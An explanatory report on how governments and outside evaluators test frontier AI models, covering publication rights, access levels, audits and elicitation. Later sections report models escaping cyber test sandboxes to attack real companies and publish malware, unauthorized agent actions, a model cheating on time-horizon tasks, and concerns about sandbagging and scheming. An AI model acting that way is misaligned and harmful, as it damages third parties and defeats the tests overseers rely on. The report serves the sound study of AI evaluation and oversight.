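CAISI and AISI have both evaluated the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) found them similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The two estimates are consistent, but the institutes share methods and work closely together, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be.

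### What a state can know, and what it keeps back

Government testers can use secret information about attackers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) calls this the particular advantage of a state evaluator, because working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive details about specific routes to harm and the people who might take them.

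Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a group trying to make a toxin kept failing at the same step. A test designer who knows this can check whether a model helps with that step. A company's biologists would have to guess which step to test, and might build a careful test of something the group could already do. Secret knowledge therefore bears on two of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart list, about relevant threats and proxy tasks.

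Both institutes work with other parts of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes coordination with national security experts, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with other federal agencies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives access to government expertise as a reason for the company's agreements with the two institutes.

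Outsiders can't assess how much this knowledge improves the tests, because the institutes have good reason to keep the best ones secret. An attacker could use a published test of a weak point in weapons production to learn where to look for help. But the secrecy also extends to results. AISI had been testing models for two years when it published its first public analysis of trends, in December 2025. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), that analysis gave aggregated results from tests of more than 30 models. Aggregated results show how fast the field is moving, but nobody can use them to check the results in one company's system card.

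The results that institutes publish on named models are mostly about cyberattacks, with much less on biology. CAISI did publish biology findings on GLM-5.2, but they cover how many sensitive questions the model's safeguards blocked, not how much the model knew.

Some findings reach the public through the developer rather than the institutes. CyberScoop reported on an OpenAI blog post about the company's work with both institutes on cyber, chemical and biological risks. OpenAI credited the American institute with insights into two new vulnerabilities. The disclosure is welcome, but OpenAI chose what to disclose about the testing of its own systems.

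AISI does not treat its own tests as certificates of safety, and wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that. It also described a pilot system with three levels. Quick automated tests came first, with a report in one to two weeks. Worrying or surprising results led to more intensive work, and the deepest level could take several weeks and include trials with human participants. The system makes sense for a small team with little time before a release, but a dangerous model could score low on the quick tests and never reach the thorough ones. AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how often this would happen.

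### Whom the testers answer to

A government institute doesn't profit from a model's release, so it doesn't have the developer's conflict of interest, but it may have others. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House's influence over the US centre had grown. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

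A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information. Three senior officials of the centre were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months before, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. According to Politico, Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September. If both accounts are right, one office had a say in how the US tested new models and in whether the UK could test them.

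The centre was poorly placed to resist such pressure. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is a fair point given its small budget.

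The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement carried by ABC News, it said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would keep the United States ahead in the technology.

The centre now seems to be publishing at least some work, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. The publications list that NIST maintains includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. Neither is a test of a new American model.

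The centre's work was under political pressure before 2026. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. However, the technical work does not seem to have been written to support a required conclusion. In that first evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in its evaluation of V4 Pro, it reported that the model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which it could have left out if it only wanted to flatter American companies.

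Another worry is that institutes depend on developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI relies on companies' goodwill, which they think it can no longer take for granted. An institute that relies on goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that supply the models it tests. It could do that without falsifying anything, by publishing late, leaving out names or choosing less awkward subjects.

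AISI has nonetheless published results that are awkward for developers. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind during AISI's own testing. Both companies' agreements with the institute were voluntary at the time. These reports are good evidence that AISI will criticise how the companies' models behave, but weaker evidence that it would publicly contradict a company's finding that a model was below a threshold. Such a contradiction could delay a release and harm the company far more.

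CAISI's most detailed public criticism has been of Chinese developers, whose cooperation it hardly needs. It could download DeepSeek's V4 Pro and run it without asking the company for anything, but it has to ask American developers for access to their unreleased models.

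## What do outside evaluators do, and who decides what they may publish?

Outside evaluators depend on developers even more than government institutes do. They need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the contract they sign can limit what they see and publish. In November 2025, OpenAI's contracts required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing their findings. By November 2026, some evaluators working with OpenAI and Anthropic could publish conclusions that the developer disliked, although the developer could still remove confidential evidence.

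### Who tests what

Three of the best-known outside evaluators focus on dangerous capabilities. SecureBio covers biology, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use its work. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, covers cyberattacks and has tested several OpenAI models. METR is known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure is relevant to whether a model could automate AI research. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

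METR also does a good deal of work that involves little or no capability testing. It lists reviews of two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, and an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents.

Other evaluators mostly study how models behave. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behavior such as deception and manipulation, and builds tools for analyzing AI agents. Goodfire examines the internal workings of models. All three work with OpenAI. Accenture, the consulting firm, is to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

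Tests of behavior can't establish whether a model could help someone make a virus, but they can affect how much to trust tests that address this question, because a model that schemes might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives possible sandbagging as a reason for letting some evaluators read reasoning traces.

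That account, from November 2025, divides OpenAI's outside testing into three kinds. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these covered scheming, cyberattacks, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine OpenAI's methods and evidence. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. Members of one panel tried their own biological scenarios on a model with its safeguards off, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

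None of these is a re-run. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss tests rather than repeat them because few had the necessary infrastructure. That reason would be less convincing for a set of virology questions, which an outside evaluator could repeat with much less infrastructure if OpenAI supplied the model and the test.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

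### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing or disclosing their work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names reports that METR, Apollo and Irregular published after such a review. Checking for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the company a say in matters unrelated to trade secrets. If an evaluator and OpenAI disagree about whether a claim is accurate, the clause lets OpenAI decide.

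The broad definition of confidential information includes the output of any model version that OpenAI has not released, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by these terms would need permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved its report. The excerpts are illustrative, so individual contracts may have been less restrictive.

Another excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial results from the public version of a model without approval. This exception is less useful for dangerous capability evaluations, which often need a safeguards-off version that the public never gets. An evaluator could report that the public version refused to help with a pathogen, but would need approval to report what help the safeguards-off version gave. The same excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the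 model would probably be obsolete by then.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms for a pilot exercise in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It covers February 16 to March 16. METR assessed the companies rather than particular releases so that it could repeat the exercise periodically.

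Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning traces, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

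None of the companies could veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Although METR has not suggested that any did, readers can't tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says no redacted information was important to those conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, though companies did remove some interesting supporting details that METR did not flag.

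METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to contest fewer redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The last choice is a loss for readers, because only someone with access to several companies could make such comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

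### GPT-5.6 Sol and the return of approval

The terms did not improve steadily. In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with safeguards turned off, and access to raw reasoning traces. It also provided a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to METR's questionnaire from the pilot. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's post only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or the post's tone because of the review.

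However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information that was public by then, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning seems justified even if OpenAI behaved well, because OpenAI had little reason to block METR's conclusion that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI would have more reason to block publication, despite the informal understanding, if an evaluator concluded the opposite.

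METR's conclusion also relied partly on OpenAI's own results. METR had run its time-horizon tasks, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider any of the resulting estimates robust. It therefore gave weight to other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and to the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Mythos 5.1, assessed largely from Anthropic's scores

METR relied on a developer's numbers even more heavily in September 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that this is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version, but with different safeguards. METR had ten business days, used scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

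METR mainly did a review, using Anthropic's benchmark scores instead of re-running the benchmarks. Its own tests were a small part of the evidence.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic about what the model could do, based on the same numbers. Having many benchmarks also makes it harder for a developer to give a false impression with a few flattering results, although Anthropic chose which scores to supply.

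Averaging many benchmarks reduces some errors in the scores but not others. If each score is off by a random amount, and the errors are independent and of similar size, the typical error in the average of 212 scores would be about 15 (√212) times smaller than the typical error in a single score. But if Anthropic's harness cut every attempt short and lowered every score by five points, the average would also be five points too low, even with another 200 benchmarks from the same harness.

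METR's own tests could have revealed such a problem if the model did much better on them than Anthropic's scores suggested. A few tests can catch a large fault that affects everything, but they are much less likely to catch a fault in one area, such as a biology test with a badly designed tool.

The short schedule may explain some of the reliance on Anthropic's numbers. Ten business days is little time to run long, difficult tasks and read what the model did, let alone build new tasks when the old ones are too easy for the model. The developer already has hundreds of scores, and an evaluator who ignored them would lose useful evidence. But METR's agreement with Anthropic is not a second measurement when both started from the same scores.

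Outside reviewers can work from more informative material than evaluation scores. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material let METR question Anthropic's reasoning in detail, but METR still had to trust that the answers were accurate and complete.

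### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's autonomous systems had earlier attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that details of the attack had alarmed the field. Anthropic said it would set up a program of embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

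Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

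The worry about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who knows how one company trains its models would be valuable to its competitors. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be the information that matters for judging risk. This is especially true of automated AI research, where evaluators need to see any evidence that a new technique has made a company's research much faster, and competitors would like to see it too.

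METR published a general statement of its approach to risk assessment on October 14, the day after the Reuters story. Its reports on Anthropic the following month follow the statement's approach to transparency, under which a developer may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. This is better for readers than the rule in the Frontier Risk Report, which let METR mention a redaction only if METR judged it highly relevant.

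On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR's team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some of its safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

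How much the public learns depends on how Anthropic uses its right to redact. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, and most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about this removal because it had the right to disclose redactions.

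Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture, and the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. More caution makes sense in biology, but biology is also where Anthropic thought Mythos 5.1 might have crossed a threshold.

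Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

### OpenAI's four pilots

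OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between them.

Apollo Research has the longest stated term. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, quotes the announcement and also gives the rule for information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish such information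 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

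Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If it found that an internal model was deceptive and the released ones were not, the published report would leave this out, but the committee would learn of it from the unredacted findings it receives.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.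 It is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to confirmation, since Goodfire is helping OpenAI improve its models rather than checking a published claim.

| Arrangement | What the developer can block or remove | What the evaluator can disclose about those limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Publication, which needs OpenAI's written approval | Nothing without permission, because the terms are confidential |
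| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Non-public information about the company, which could also leave silently | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Conclusions that depend on non-public information | METR disclosed OpenAI's approval right in a post that OpenAI approved |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Non-public information, but not the whole report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |
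| Apollo at OpenAI, four months from November 2026 | Confidential information; unconfirmed information from employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | Non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

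OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, already allowed time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense when an evaluator has found a way around a safeguard that attackers could use. It makes less sense when the evaluator finds that a model is more capable than its developer thought, because people outside the company may need to know that before release.

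Critics argued that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from raising concerns. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

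OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots that focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four evaluators is assigned to repeat OpenAI's biology or cyber tests, or to check whether a model has crossed the thresholds for those risks. METR's October work at Anthropic came closer to such a check because it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

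## How much access does an evaluator need to check a developer's result?

An evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability a few times, which may take no more than an ordinary account. Checking a developer's finding that a model lacks the ability is much harder and takes the most access, because the evaluator has to rule out refusals, weak elicitation and sandbagging as reasons the model didn't show it.

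*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time to test it.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its responses. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see part of the model's inner workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the model's activations (the values it computes as it works) and fine-tune it in more flexible ways.

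| Access | A claim the evaluator can check | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model gets the published score on the developer's test | The score would stay low after further training |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on relevant examples barely raises a low score | The model's internal activity shows no sign of sandbagging |
| White-box | Known methods find no sign of sandbagging in the model's activations | The company has no more dangerous model elsewhere |

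Black-box access can still be far better than what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues' definition includes models with safeguards off, raw reasoning traces and the ability to switch off classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. An evaluator with only the public product has to deal with refusals, and usage limits may allow too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Reasoning traces can help show whether a model refused, gave up or lacked the knowledge to proceed.

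Black-box access can also include checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint did well on a virology test and the final model did badly, an evaluator would have reason to suspect that safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do, because a little extra training may bring out abilities that prompts do not. Another grey-box tool is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator who asks it ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Log-probabilities can give the 30% directly. They help less with models that reason before answering, because the probability of an answer then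 depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

The case for white-box access rests mostly on research with open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried using such access on a closed model. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026, is a step toward doing so.

### Documents and interviews

Some claims are about the developer's work, so an evaluator cannot check them even with full access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information an evaluator might need: the training data, the settings and tools of the released system, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards.

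A developer can share any of these in more or less detail. For test results, the least it can share is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report that assurance but could not check it. Full transcripts would let an evaluator see whether the developer had published only its best runs.

Developers have shared the least about training data. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have shared more than basics, such as which topics it had included or left out. Evaluators can't tell from such basics whether particular test questions were in the data. An evaluator who suspects contamination would have to write new questions, as OpenAI did for Astra.

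Interviews can reveal where a company's staff depart from its written procedures. Brundage and colleagues recommend talking to people in safety, security, policy and engineering, and comparing their accounts with records of past decisions. METR's correction to Anthropic's staff survey came from correspondence of this sort, and testing Claude Opus 4.6 would not have exposed the mistake.

### Time

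The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators in 2025 often had much less. METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with only simple harnesses, and that it expected better performance with more effort. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

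The length of access varies more in 2026. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half of what the code recommends. At OpenAI, Transluce has six weeks of access and Apollo has four months, but both are mainly studying how models behave.

A short window also makes other access less useful, since an evaluator with five days can't read thousands of transcripts. Deeper model access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs. But during a long window, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluator tested.

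Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, all of which allow at least 20 business days. They think developers could already provide the middle level, which includes fine-tuning, log-probabilities and detailed descriptions of internal tests. They based the levels on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than the paper suggests.

### How much confidence each kind of audit supports

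Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit can justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as its models. A sound test of one model can mislead if the company uses a riskier model internally, or later changes the tools and filters around the tested model.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
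| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective use of favorable results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
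| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |

In January 2026 they placed the best existing work at AAL-1, where auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

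Starting at AAL-2, auditors re-run a sample of the developer's evaluations to verify that it ran them as described. The pilots inside OpenAI have some features of AAL-2, such as longer stays and, for some evaluators, conversations with staff. But they don't include re-runs, the part of AAL-2 that would most directly check a published score.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

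The two papers agree that outside evaluators have too little access, but the papers aren't quite independent. They came out in the same month, and Aidan Homewood and Stephen Casper co-wrote both.

### Leaks and staff time

More access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. They wrote their report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, and they call their ratings indicative.

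They found some risk in every type of access. Even someone who can only send prompts could collect enough answers to train a partial copy of the model. One leak they cite happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The two papers on access disagree about how risky fine-tuning is. Hurel and colleagues put it in the riskiest category, the ability to change a model's internals, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant hidden behavior that affects later users. Charnock and colleagues include it in the access level that they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Charnock and colleagues seem right if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that stays on the developer's servers, because other users would never receive that copy. The copy could still be dangerous if someone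 stole the evaluator's login.

Developers can reduce these risks by logging what evaluators do and making their accounts expire automatically. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its answers. This limits leaks, but presumably also leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could let an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. The developer would then be unable to train its next model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

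Most of these measures take up the developer's staff time. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms, so that the developer doesn't have to negotiate each test from scratch.

### When tests reached real systems

In a cyber test, the model is supposed to attack, so the test environment has to contain the attack. In the summer of 2026, several test environments failed to do so. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three break-ins, all during capture-the-flag challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

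Irregular had built the environments for those challenges. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connected. In the most damaging incident, Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, 15 real systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the incidents at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing its account.

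Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet begun its investigation. Gathering them revealed that Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It had since re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the targets were real, and the model continued to take harmful actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

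An evaluator with only the original transcripts could easily have looked no further than the July explanation. METR's agreement gives it eight weeks of access to transcripts and employees, with an option to extend. Anthropic said in July that it was also discussing letting METR run the models.

In its own incident in July, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents together took 19 unauthorized actions, according to Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but that this caused no real-world harm.

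These incidents disrupted outside testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by August 31, Reuters reported. The company asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This is a reasonable response to a failure in a partner's environment, but it also lets the developer set another condition on who may test its models, which may be hardest for small evaluators to meet.

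AISI no longer gives models internet access by default during tests, and has worked on its security and monitoring. Testing without internet access is safer but less realistic, and a model may score lower if it can't look things up online. AISI's cyber results from before and after the change may therefore not be directly comparable.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, probably more because of the White House's request than because of the July incident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern at AISI.

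### What anyone can check about an open-weight model

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and can also fine-tune it and examine its internals. They face no deadline and no contract restricting publication, and another team can repeat the work years later on exactly the same model. Developers of closed models often replace or withdraw old versions, which can make a later re-run impossible.

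However, this freedom usually starts only at release, when a warning may come too late. A developer can restrict a closed model after an evaluator finds a problem, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Running large models also requires expensive hardware.

Charnock and colleagues treat information as a separate part of access, and having the weights doesn't provide it. The developer may keep its training data, private tests and transcripts secret, so outsiders can measure what the model does but may be unable to reproduce the developer's score. They also can't see whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model, or the internal thresholds behind its decision to publish this one. OpenAI withheld those thresholds even from METR for gpt-oss.

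## How far can elicitation effort change the result?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it too few resources, and the score alone doesn't show which. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget could move the same model across a capability threshold.

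More elicitation effort can nearly double a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, according to figures from Pimpale and colleagues cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). In other tests, extra effort made almost no difference.

### The harness

Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In another, the model writes a full plan before it starts. The most elaborate harness splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

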